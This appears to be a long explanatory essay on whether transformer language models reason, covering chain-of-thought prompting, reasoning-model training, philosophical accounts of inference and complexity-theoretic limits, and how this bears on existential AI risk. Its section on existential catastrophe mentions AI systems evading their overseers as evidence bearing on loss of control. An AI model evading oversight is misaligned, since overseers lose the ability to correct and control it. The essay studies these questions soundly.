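# Can Current AI Architectures Reason, and Does the Answer Bear on Existential Risk?

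## The two questions and the background to them

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text and then, usually, train further to follow instructions. Nearly all current LLMs use a design called the transformer. People who study these models disagree about whether they reason or only imitate reasoning. Another dispute, among people who study the dangers of AI, is about how likely systems of the coming years are to threaten humanity's survival or its control over its future. Many writers treat the two questions as one, and disputes about the danger often depend on what each side believes about whether LLMs reason.

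The question about reasoning is whether an existing language model, when it solves a problem that takes several steps, internally works out the answer through steps that follow from one another or reaches it some other way, such as by resemblance to solved problems in its training data. The question about risk is how probable it is that AI systems will, by a given date, cause human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects.

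The question about reasoning concerns models that exist now. Anyone with access to one can run it ten thousand times, change a number in the problem, delete half of its written working or inspect the values inside the network. An answer would describe a process, and good enough experiments could in principle confirm or refute that description for a given model, though test scores alone could not. In *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, a July 2026 essay in Quanta Magazine, Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University and Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI both accept that an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open problem in mathematics. Bubeck holds that the model reasons as a human would. Kambhampati's working hypothesis is that such models perform "approximate retrieval" from their training data, which he places between reasoning and pattern matching, but closer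 to pattern matching.

The question about risk concerns systems that nobody has built yet, the companies that will deploy them, the governments that may restrain those companies, and the defences that exist at the time. An answer is a probability that a catastrophe will happen by a given date. Experiments on today's models can raise or lower that probability but cannot confirm it. Even the arrival of the date may settle little, because a forecaster who gave a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2070 would not be proved wrong if none had happened by then.

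### How a language model produces text

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. For instance, GPT-5's software splits a long number into groups of three digits. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 added long numbers more accurately when their length was a multiple of three.

To produce one token, the model takes in all the text so far and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. For a prompt x, the probability of a whole answer t₁ … tₙ is therefore a product of one-step probabilities:

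P(t₁ … tₙ | x) = P(t₁ | x) × P(t₂ | x, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | x, t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

The software can pick the most probable token every time, or it can draw one at random according to the probabilities. With random draws, the same model may answer the same question differently on two tries.

At each step, a transformer represents every token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, brings in information from earlier in the text. The vector at position i receives a weighted sum Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ, where vⱼ carries information from position j and the weights aᵢⱼ, which add up to one, depend on how well the vectors at the two positions match. The second part, a small feed-forward network, then transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the vector at the final position determines the scores for the next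 token.

For example, in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) partly reverse-engineered a two-layer transformer that multiplies four-digit numbers. In the first layer, attention picks out pairs of digits, one from each number, and the network stores their products at various positions in the text. In the second layer, attention collects the stored products needed for the next digit of the answer.

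A network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections. A training algorithm, rather than a programmer, adjusts these weights whenever the network predicts badly. In pre-training, the longest stage, a model passes through billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues. Developers therefore have to find out by experiment what procedure, if any, a model has acquired for a given kind of problem.

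### From step-by-step prompting to reasoning models

A model has a fixed number of layers, so if it must answer immediately, it has the same number of stages of computation for a hard problem as for an easy one. Writing intermediate text gives it more. Each token it writes becomes part of its input, so it can use earlier results, and each further token adds another pass through the layers. Researchers call this text a chain of thought.

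The term "chain of thought" comes from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, January 2022), which put a few worked solutions into the prompt before the problem to be solved. In one problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. When the sample problems came with only their answers, the model answered 27. When a sample included its working, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the method more than doubled the success rate of the largest models. It did not help small models, which wrote fluent but illogical chains; the gains appeared only at around 100 billion weights. Other researchers found in the same year that the instruction "Let's think step by step" also helped, even without worked solutions.

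Multiplication shows the same effect. *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical treatment of the subject, describes a model that gets 473 × 45 wrong when asked directly (the product is 21,285). On three other products, the model gets one right without worked steps in the prompt and all three right with them. The sample is tiny, but the result is in line with what Wei and colleagues had found on much larger samples.

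These methods depended on the person writing the prompt, whereas developers train a reasoning model to write a long chain of thought without being asked. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the idea to work from 2021 to 2023, in which researchers sampled several solutions to a problem, evaluated them, and sometimes trained the model further on the successful ones. OpenAI's o1, announced on 12 September 2024, brought the approach to the public. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the AIME, a competition exam for the strongest American high-school students, with one attempt at each, while the earlier GPT-4o solved 12%. OpenAI described the training only in outline and did not show users the raw chains of thought.

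The Chinese company DeepSeek published a full recipe four months later. As DeepSeek-AI (2025) explains in *DeepSeek-R1*, the training used reinforcement learning, in which a model's outputs earn a numerical reward and training makes the better-rewarded outputs more likely. For each question the model, called R1-Zero, writes 16 answers. A program rewards each one for a correct final result and for keeping to a set format. Each answer then receives an "advantage":

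A = (its reward − the average reward of the 16) / (the standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

If four of the 16 answers are correct, and each correct answer gets a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0, then, ignoring the reward for format, the correct answers have an advantage of about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training makes the tokens in the correct answers more probable and those in the wrong answers less probable. Over the whole run, R1-Zero's score on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its chains of thought grew much longer, although the rules gave no reward for length.

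The reward also does not depend on whether the steps are valid. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) says that this type of training reinforces any reasoning trace that yields a correct answer. The rise in scores is good evidence that long chains help, but it does not establish what the chains are. The name "reasoning model" describes how developers made the model, not whether it reasons.

By late 2026 the strongest models had gone far beyond competition exams. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) credits language models with solving some of Paul Erdős's open conjectures and with a proof on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, which are the subject of a million-dollar prize problem. Agents, which are models given tools so they can carry out long tasks with little supervision, have transformed software engineering.

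### Architecture, model and system

"AI cannot multiply" can be a claim about an architecture, a model or a system. An architecture is the design of a network, including how many layers it has, how attention works and how its parts connect. A model is an architecture with the weights produced by training. A system is a model plus everything around it, such as a calculator, a memory, a web browser, checking software or other copies of the model. Bengio and colleagues give GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system.

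The small multiplying network described above shows that one architecture can produce models with very different abilities. Bai and colleagues trained the same two-layer design in two ways. When the training examples held only the problem and its answer, the network got fewer than 1% of four-digit by four-digit products right, and a larger version with twelve layers did no better. When the examples included the working at first and the researchers gradually removed it during training, the network reached 100% without writing out any steps. Someone who saw only the failures might have concluded that the architecture could not do the task.

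The gap between model and system can be just as wide. Bolton and colleagues had five small models complete expressions of the form "a × b =" with no room for intermediate steps. Google's Gemma 4 E2B got 40% of the products right when both numbers had two digits, but only 0.8% when one had three digits and the other four. Giving the model a calculator would remove that weakness without changing its weights. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a class of test problems on this contrast. It includes arithmetic with numbers in the trillions, which the open models they tested could hardly ever do without tools.

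Bie and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to add numbers of up to 100 digits. Without tools, it made more mistakes as the numbers grew. It did far better when it could write and run short programs, and the remaining errors occurred when it didn't run a program or miscopied the result.

Language models are also much less prone to bad arithmetic than they were. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) gave ten models 220 problems, with a budget of 32,768 tokens for each. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon got every product right, up to 20 digits by 20, and made mistakes only on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. The tiny Qwen3.5-0.8B solved 23 of the 220. Mohsenvand then trained an add-on about 1% of that model's size and placed the model in a program that shows it three cells of a written sum at a time and records the digits it returns. The combination got all 220 right. The program itself supplies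 none of the digits in the results, so whether the model or the whole system deserves the credit depends partly on where one draws the boundary between them.

The word "transformer" covers a range of architectures. Only six of the 24 layers in Qwen3.5-0.8B use full attention, and the other eighteen use a substitute that needs less computation. A finding about what pure transformers can or cannot compute may need checking before anyone applies it to such a hybrid.

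Most experiments on reasoning test a model, and some theorems are about an architecture. Forecasts of catastrophe are about whole systems, which may include tools that compensate for a weakness that an experiment found in the model.

### Existential catastrophe and the near future

The philosopher Toby Ord defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This is the usual definition, and Carlsmith (2021) adopts it in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Extinction is the clearest case, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also includes the irreversible collapse of civilisation and the permanent disempowerment of humanity, in which people survive but can never again decide their own future. The number of deaths is therefore a poor measure of whether a catastrophe is existential. A war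 or an engineered epidemic that killed hundreds of millions would not be existential if the survivors could rebuild.

Loss of control is a neighbouring term that is easy to confuse with existential catastrophe. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* applies it to scenarios in which advanced AI systems operate outside human control with no clear path to regaining it. People may still find a path later. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) calls loss of control "strict" only when no later action could bring recovery, and calls the less absolute cases "bounded". Evidence that a model has evaded its overseers for a few hours bears directly on loss of control, but it bears on existential catastrophe only with further assumptions about scale and permanence.

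"Near-future" has no agreed meaning. Bengio and colleagues look ahead to 2030 and find it plausible that progress by then will have stalled, continued at its present rate or sped up dramatically. Carlsmith chose 2070 so that he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether his claims were right. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of the field, covers one argument that runs to 2100. Two people who give the same probability for different dates do not agree, because the chance of an event by 2100 includes the chance of it by 2070.

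The date also matters because, as Carlsmith notes, it can affect how much evidence today's systems provide about future risks, although his main arguments do not depend on when dangerous systems arrive. Systems built by 2030 will probably descend from today's designs, so a lasting weakness in those designs would be strong evidence about the risks by that date. It might be very little evidence about the risks by 2070, since half a century is ample time to replace the transformer.

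## What would count as genuine reasoning

Whether today's designs have a lasting weakness in reasoning depends on what reasoning is, which philosophers disagreed about long before language models existed. The rough definition, on which a reasoner works out an answer through steps that follow from one another, leaves open whether the reasoner needs beliefs or has to understand why the steps follow. Accounts of reasoning range from some that include pocket calculators to others that exclude all machines.

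### Reasoning as a change of belief

The philosopher Gilbert Harman thought that people confuse reasoning with proof. His *Logic and Reasoning* (1984) defines reasoning as a procedure for revising beliefs, which can mean dropping old beliefs as well as adding new ones. A rule of logic such as modus ponens (from "p" and "if p then q", q follows) concerns which statements imply which, not what to believe. Suppose someone believes that a shop is open and that its lights are on whenever it is open, and then sees that the lights are off. Logic shows that these three beliefs cannot all be true, but not which one to give up. Harman adds that even when beliefs don't conflict, people have no reason to draw most of the conclusions that follow from them, because doing so would fill a finite mind with trivialities. His *Change in View* (1986) keeps a weaker link between logic and reasoning, holding that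 if one's beliefs immediately imply something, that can be a reason to believe it.

Testing only whether a model draws the valid conclusion from given premises therefore misses part of what Harman means by reasoning. A fuller test would include premises that lead to an absurdity, to see whether the model rejects one of them. People also disagree about whether a language model has any beliefs to revise. Its weights normally stay fixed during a conversation, so any revision would have to happen in the text or in the vectors the network computes from it.

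### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

Paul Boghossian agrees that inference changes beliefs but thinks it requires more. In the main example of *What is inference?* (Boghossian 2012), someone wakes up, recalls that it rained last night, knows that if it rained the streets are wet, and concludes that they are wet. Boghossian's "taking condition" requires this person to take the premises to support the conclusion, and to draw the conclusion for that reason. Otherwise, he argues, nothing would distinguish inference from one thought setting off another. *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (Boghossian 2018) describes a depressive who, whenever he thinks he is having fun, goes on to think of all the suffering in the world. The content of the first thought triggers the second, but he has not inferred the second from the first.

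The standard objection comes from Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue, *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*. The Tortoise accepts two premises: (A) things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and (B) two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. It does not accept the conclusion (Z), that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles gets it to accept (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise still does not accept Z, so Achilles has to add that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and the list never ends. If taking the premises to support the conclusion means believing a statement like C, the thinker seems to need another inference to get from A, B and C to Z.

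Boghossian replies that people can see that certain conclusions follow without inferring it. He adds that this state can guide thought without an inference, much as a tennis player's intention to play a backhand to any ball on the left guides the stroke. Others are not persuaded. Crispin Wright (2012), commenting on Boghossian, would drop the taking condition. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that the condition cannot account for all the knowledge people ordinarily gain by inference. *The Hereby-Commit Account of Inference* keeps a version of the condition but denies that the taking comes before the inference, because to infer the conclusion is already to take the premises as support.

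Harman replies to the Tortoise that, besides premises, a thinker needs a readiness to move from them to a conclusion. This applies to machines too. Writing a rule into a language model's prompt adds another premise, like C in Carroll's dialogue. Whether the model then applies the rule depends on its weights.

Boghossian excludes machines for a different reason. He is interested in inference as something people do and can be held responsible for, and nobody holds a machine responsible for its reasoning, only its designers, builders or users. No test score or finding about a machine's internal mechanism could therefore lead him to include it.

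### The functional account

In the simplest form of the functional account, reasoning is any process that reliably moves from premises to what follows from them, whether a brain or a circuit carries it out and whether or not anyone is responsible for it.

Hilary Kornblith defends a related view, that reasoning is any interaction among states that represent the world, provided the interaction depends on what those states represent. One of his examples is the piping plover, a shore bird that feigns a broken wing to lure predators from its nest but stops doing so for an animal it has found to be harmless. Boghossian's depressive is a counterexample to Kornblith's version, since his thoughts also interact because of their content. He is not a counterexample to the simple version, because the world's suffering does not follow from his having fun.

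The simple version also has problems. A device that answered "2 + 2 = 4" to any premises would be perfectly reliable, since a necessary truth follows from anything. The simple version also implies that a person who reasons badly is not reasoning at all, which seems wrong. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, point out that a mathematics teacher who marks a student's inference as incorrect does not conclude that the student made no inference.

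One repair is to look for a rule instead of a success rate. Gottlieb and colleagues describe the view of the philosophers Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum that a step is an inference when a rule built into the mind produces it because of the structure of the thoughts, regardless of their content. Interference may spoil most of the results without removing the rule. On this view, a model's right and wrong answers are not enough to show whether it has the rule, so researchers have to find out how it produces them.

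### Four test cases

The accounts differ on which familiar cases count as genuine reasoning. The theorem prover here is a program that derives theorems from axioms by fixed rules of logic.

| Case | Harman: revising beliefs | Boghossian: taking premises as support | Simple functional account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | No; it has no beliefs | No; nobody holds it responsible | Yes, for arithmetic |
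| Theorem prover | No; it produces proofs, not changes of belief | No, as with the calculator | Yes, within its logic |
| Student reciting memorised proofs | No, unless the proof changes what the student believes | No, unless the student sees why the lines follow | Yes for the proofs learned, no for others |
| Person answering on autopilot | Yes, if a belief changes for a reason | Yes, if a tacit grasp of the support guides the answer | Yes, if the process is reliable |

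The accounts disagree most sharply about the theorem prover. Every step it takes is valid, and mathematicians may rely on it more than on a colleague, yet Harman and Boghossian would both deny that it reasons. So a model that does not reason in their senses may still get things right.

Sceptics suspect that language models resemble a student who has memorised the proofs in a textbook. An examiner who sets only those proofs cannot tell this student from one who could have found them alone, but changing the problems would reveal the difference. Calling a system "reliable" therefore means little without specifying which problems it is reliable on.

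Boghossian compares quick inference to unlocking a phone. People first follow the instructions deliberately and later do it without paying attention, but they can usually recall the rule when something goes wrong. He thinks people make ordinary quick inferences in the same way, guided by a tacit grasp that the premises support the conclusion. Finishing a familiar proverb automatically involves no such grasp. So a fast answer from a model, without written steps, is not in itself evidence against reasoning.

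### Block's lookup-table machine

The philosopher Ned Block works out an extreme form of the examiner's difficulty in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He starts from Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Block first revises the test so that the result doesn't depend on a gullible judge or a lucky choice of questions. Under the revised test, intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to anything anyone might type, in any order. He then describes a machine that has this capacity but, he argues, no intelligence.

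Block imagines a machine whose programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour in which one party's contributions all make sense. The list is enormous but finite, because people can type only so much in an hour. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, the machine picks a conversation that begins with A, B, C and types its fourth sentence. Its replies are always sensible, but Block says that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", since any clever pun it makes is one that a programmer thought of.

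Block claims that replies which merely echo someone else's thinking are no evidence of intelligence, and that behaviour alone, however good, cannot rule out that a machine's replies are of this kind. He does not require human-like processing, since Martians who behaved as people do would be intelligent even if their minds worked quite differently. He also accepts that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, not just that of its makers.

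*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the defect in his machine lies in its linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings. *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) argues that, in practice, no machine could pass Turing's test by memorisation alone. This is plausible, because even if the judge had just ten sentences to choose from at each of 100 turns, a lookup table would need 10¹⁰⁰ branches, and the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block can reply that he is attacking a definition, so his machine need only be possible in principle.

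Size matters more when judging a real model, because no model can store an answer to every question people might ask. Good answers to a wide range of unforeseeable questions are therefore evidence that the model does more than look up answers, though the evidence is weaker when the questions resemble published ones.

John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment from 1980, concerns understanding. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows an English rulebook for answering Chinese messages with Chinese symbols. Readers outside think a Chinese speaker wrote the replies. Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding. But if the rulebook contained the rules of a logic, the person would carry out a valid deduction without knowing what it was about. On the functional account, that is reasoning, whether or not anything in the room understands the deduction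 or consciously experiences it. Evidence that a model carries out such steps would therefore leave open whether it understands them or is conscious of them.

### Wishful mnemonics and approximate retrieval

Computer scientists have had their own version of this dispute. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) complains of "wishful mnemonics", the habit of naming parts of a program after the abilities the programmer hopes they have. In a passage quoted by Quanta Magazine, he says a researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" is begging the question. He recommends a meaningless name such as "G0034", so that the researcher has to argue from what the loop does.

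Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, make the same complaint about the terms "chain of thought" and "reasoning trace", and prefer "derivational trace". DeepSeek's developers saw a moment of insight when their model wrote "aha". Kambhampati and colleagues object that the model has no inner state like the one a person expresses by saying "aha", and that the only change on its next pass is one more token in the input. They ask whether the text leads to the solution in any logical way, and set aside whether the process is human-like, which they find hard to define.

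In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) describes what language models do as "approximate retrieval". A database returns a stored record exactly, but he says a language model rebuilds a probable continuation word by word, mixing pieces of what it has seen, so it cannot guarantee to reproduce even a memorised answer in full. He attributes both the models' inventiveness and their false statements to this mixing. He also notes that the old interview question of why manhole covers are round may have tested analytical skill at first. Now it mostly shows whether the candidate has studied lists of interview questions, and a language model can train on far more of those than any candidate.

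Kambhampati's group tested whether GPT-4 was planning or retrieving by giving it problems about stacking blocks. About 30% of its plans were correct. When the group disguised the names of the actions and objects but kept the problems otherwise the same, GPT-4's performance collapsed. Ordinary planning programs have no trouble with such changes. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the test still illustrates the hypothesis's prediction that a process based on resemblance to familiar text should do worse when the words change but the structure doesn't. Kambhampati has since extended the idea to reasoning models. He told Quanta that their chains of thought work like words a person mumbles to jog their memory, which can help without recording any reasoning.

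"Approximate retrieval" needs the same scrutiny as "reasoning", because McDermott's advice applies to unflattering names too. If every new success counts as retrieval from a larger store, no result could refute the retrieval hypothesis. Kambhampati came close to arguing this way in 2024, when he wrote that if further training on planning problems improved a model's plans, it would only have turned planning into retrieval. He also counted a shortcut as reasoning only if whoever used it could establish from first principles that it was correct, a test that much human problem-solving would fail.

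Philosophers have proposed similar descriptions. According to *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025), a person who sees smoke infers that there is a fire, whereas a model given the word "smoke" predicts the word "fire" because the two often occur together. The model's output can still match what reasoning would produce, because its training text contains so much human reasoning.

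Gottlieb and colleagues conclude that LLMs, if they think at all, think only by association. They classify a step in thought by what can change it. Someone who got sick after eating lutefisk, a Nordic fish dish, will feel queasy at the smell even after learning that poison caused the sickness. Argument does not remove the association, but repeated harmless exposure may. In their view, further training on text changes a model in the way that exposure changes this person's reaction, and training on human ratings works like reward and punishment. They find the effect of conversation on a model harder to classify, but deny that it changes the model's steps rationally.

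The test has a weakness, because how a process came about does not settle what it is. The small multiplying network described earlier learned only through weight adjustments, and nobody gave it reasons, yet the way it multiplies looks much more like a procedure than an association of ideas.

### Whether the demand for "real" reasoning has testable content

Some researchers would drop the question. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) describes a language model as an implicit Markov kernel, a rule that turns the text so far into next-token probabilities. The paper finds no meaningful difference between "reasoning" in such a model and statistical inference, and recommends studying properties that researchers can measure. Bubeck told Quanta that it is more productive to discuss what models can do than to explain away their successes. Tal Linzen of New York University and Google,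 whose laboratory has published results critical of the models, wants a system that applies an algorithm reliably, regardless of what people call it.

The dispute is partly about what "reasoning" means. If one person uses the word to mean a process that someone can answer for, and another uses it to mean any reliable process, no experiment on a calculator will settle their disagreement. But how a model produces its answers also matters, and describing it as a Markov kernel leaves that out. A lookup table and a program that works its answers out both fit that description, and the two could agree on every problem so far and differ on the next. Similarly, a student who has memorised proofs may get the same mark as one who can construct them, but any teacher would expect their marks to differ on a new problem.

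Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Quanta that to trust AI models, people need them to give right answers for the right reasons. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) adds that whether the models reason affects how closely people need to supervise them. A claim that a model does or does not reason is testable to the extent that it predicts what the model will do on new problems, or when someone interferes with its working.

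### Five testable senses

"Genuine reasoning" can mean at least five things that researchers can investigate with proofs or experiments. A model may have some of them without the others.

1. What an architecture can compute. The question is whether any setting of the weights would let a network of a given design solve every instance of a problem, however long. Mathematicians can sometimes settle this by proof, without testing a model. A positive answer does not mean that training will find those weights.

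2. Carrying out a procedure. A model does this if it applies a known method, such as long multiplication, correctly at every step, including on problems longer than those in its training. A pocket calculator does so for arithmetic, up to the limit of its display, and can do nothing else.

3. Transfer to unfamiliar problems. Researchers change the words, numbers or setting of a problem while keeping its structure, or devise one unlike anything in the training data, and see whether the model still succeeds. They often give people the same problems for comparison. The student who has only memorised proofs would fail.

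4. Written steps that produce the answer. Here the issue is whether the chain of thought in fact leads to the result. Experimenters can delete or corrupt a step and see whether the answer changes. If it does not, the model may still have worked the answer out internally, in steps that it did not write down.

5. Reliably reaching correct new results. This requires correct answers that nobody had before, and a record of how often the attempts fail. Experts or checking software can verify a result without knowing how the model found it. A system that makes thousands of guesses and discards the bad ones may do well by this standard even if the model inside it is usually wrong.

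## What a transformer can compute, with and without written steps

What a transformer can compute depends heavily on whether it may write anything down before it answers.

### Why the number of layers matters

Suppose five objects stand in a row and someone reads out a list of shuffles, such as "swap the first and the third" or "move the last to the front". Most people would work out the final order by tracking the order after each shuffle, so each step depends on the one before.

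A transformer that has to answer immediately cannot go through a long list in this way. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) explains that in one pass, information goes through at most as many dependent steps as the network has layers. A longer list gives the network more vectors to process in parallel, but no extra layers.

A network could use fewer rounds by merging neighbouring shuffles in pairs. This turns 1,024 shuffles into 512, then 256, and after ten rounds leaves a single shuffle with the same effect as the whole list. About a million shuffles would take twenty rounds. The number of rounds still grows with the list, so a network with a fixed number of layers will have too few for a long enough list, unless there is a better method that takes the same number of rounds for every list.

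### The class TC0

Theorists study this limit by comparing transformers with circuits. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes a circuit as a network of simple gates, each of which computes a 0 or a 1 from its inputs. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate reverses its single input. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1, which makes it useful for counting.

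A circuit takes inputs of only one length, so a general solution to a problem is a family of circuits, one for each length n. TC0 is the class of yes-or-no problems that such a family can solve under two restrictions. The depth of the circuits, meaning the longest path from an input to the output, must stay below a fixed limit however long the input gets. The number of gates may grow no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. Each gate may read any number of inputs. TC0 therefore contains the problems that many simple counters, working in parallel, can solve in a fixed number of rounds.

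TC0 includes deciding whether a string has more 1s than 0s, which takes a single gate. It also includes parity (deciding whether the number of 1s is even) and multiplying two long numbers.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, start from their earlier theorem that a transformer that answers without intermediate steps can solve only problems in TC0. Roughly, this is because attention sums contributions from many positions, and circuits of fixed depth can compute such sums. Each layer then corresponds to a few rounds of gates, so a fixed number of layers gives a circuit of fixed depth. The theorem assumes that the network stores numbers with limited precision, which may grow only logarithmically with input length.

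Tracking five objects through a series of shuffles seems to lie outside TC0. Parity is easier because the order of the 1s doesn't matter, so counting them is enough. The order of the shuffles does matter, but with four objects or fewer the problem still breaks down into a few stages that need only counting, which isn't possible with five.

The merging method solves the five-object problem with circuits whose depth grows as the logarithm of n and whose gates have at most two inputs. NC1 is the class of problems that such circuits can solve. The five-object problem is among the hardest in NC1, in the sense that if it belonged to TC0, every other problem in NC1 would too. So the claim that a transformer cannot track five objects through arbitrarily long lists without writing anything depends on the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 are different.

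Nobody has proved this conjecture. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) calls it widely believed but unproven, and *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) lists proving strong limits on TC0 among the field's central open problems. AI systems have recently settled some related questions. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Lance Fortnow writes in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the result provides no technique for separating the traditional complexity classes, which include TC0 and NC1. Widely held conjectures can also turn out to be false. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Aaronson mentions that the two companies had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which led him to lower his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%.

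### How written steps lift the limit

A chain of thought removes the obstacle by adding passes through the layers. The model can write down the current order after every shuffle. Working out each new order then means applying a single shuffle to the last one, which takes only a few layers.

Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how a transformer's computational power depends on the number of steps it may write for an input of length n.

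| Written steps | What a transformer can solve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 | Parity |
| About log n | At most what a computer can solve with memory proportional to log n | They know of no problem for which so few steps help |
| About n | Every task that needs only a fixed number of states, and some others | Tracking five objects |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the class P, the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time | Deciding whether a set of if-then rules can all hold |

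The last two rows follow from a construction that imitates a Turing machine, an idealised computer with a finite set of rules and an unlimited tape. At each step the machine reads the symbol under its head, writes a symbol, moves the head and changes its internal state. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can imitate t steps of such a machine by writing t tokens, each recording what the machine did in one step.

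The hard part is finding the symbol currently under the head, because the transformer has no tape, only a record of past steps. It can compute the head's position at any step by adding up the moves, then use attention to find the latest step at which the head was in the same position. However, attention computes averages, so position x after i steps comes out as x/i, and the same position gives different values at different steps. The construction therefore forms the vector (x/i, 1/i, −x/i, −1/i) and scales it to length one. The scaled vector depends only on x, and two such vectors have an inner product of 1 only if their positions are the same.

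With no limit on the number of steps, a transformer can therefore compute anything that a computer can. The proof uses an idealised form of attention and slightly changes how the network normalises its vectors. It also doesn't address how much computation the steps would take. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens (n = 1,000), n³ steps would mean generating a billion tokens, and Merrill and Sabharwal think polynomially long chains from a large model are probably impractical. Some tasks have solutions that are too long to write out, such as the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, whose shortest solution roughly doubles in length with every added disc.

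While these results show how many steps are enough, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, studied the minimum number needed. They assumed that only a fixed amount of information about earlier text can reach each new token. On that assumption, the number of tokens a model needs to decide whether a string has more 1s than 0s grows at least in proportion to the string's length. To decide whether a network of one-way links has a route between two points, it needs a number of tokens that grows at least in proportion to the number of links. Much as they predicted, GPT-5.2's chains grew roughly in proportion to the input, and it did far worse when given too few tokens. A circuit can decide whether a string has more 1s than 0s with a single majority gate, so which problems count as hard depends on how theorists idealise the transformer.

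### What a transformer can learn

These theorems all concern whether suitable weights exist, not whether training finds them. Multiplication is in TC0, yet Bai and colleagues' small network failed at it until its training included the intermediate steps.

A chain of thought makes the gap more important. Developers can train a model only on chains of limited length, but they want it to solve longer problems too, an ability called length generalisation. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) examines when theory can guarantee this. It uses C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs work largely by counting and comparing earlier tokens. Researchers had already shown that if a C-RASP program solves a task, an idealised learner that has seen long enough examples will also get longer ones right.

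Kraus and colleagues proved that any yes-or-no problem a C-RASP program can solve by writing a chain of thought is already in TC0. Their theorem assumes a fixed, finite set of tokens and the standard position encodings, which represent each token's place in the sequence. So although a transformer with a chain of thought can express a method for tracking five objects through a list of any length, there is no guarantee that a model trained on short lists will extend the method to long ones if the problem is outside TC0, as most theorists believe. If the test length increases with the training length in certain ways, the idealised learner will keep failing however long its training examples become.

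Two operations cause the difficulty. One is returning to a particular place in a long text, such as the 57th shuffle when writing the 57th order. Kraus and colleagues solve this with "signpost" tokens, unique labels placed next to each item in the input. In its chain, the model repeats the label of the item it needs, and attention matches it to the same label in the input. The researchers start the labels of each short example at a random point in the label sequence so that every label gets some training.

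The other difficult operation is finding the latest of several values. Suppose a memory cell starts at 0 and the chain records that it was later set to 1, then 0, then 1. To find the current value, the model has to pick out the last entry. Kraus and colleagues instead have the chain log the old value with each new one, as 0→1, 1→0, 0→1. The cell has changed to 1 twice and away from 1 once, so it must hold 1. The model can therefore find the current value by counting the changes, regardless of their order.

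They proved that, with signposts and logged changes, the idealised learner can learn the behaviour of any Turing machine and extend it to longer inputs, using a chain whose length is proportional to the machine's running time. The theorem needs an unlimited supply of labels, but N/2 labels are enough for a real model that can read at most N tokens at once.

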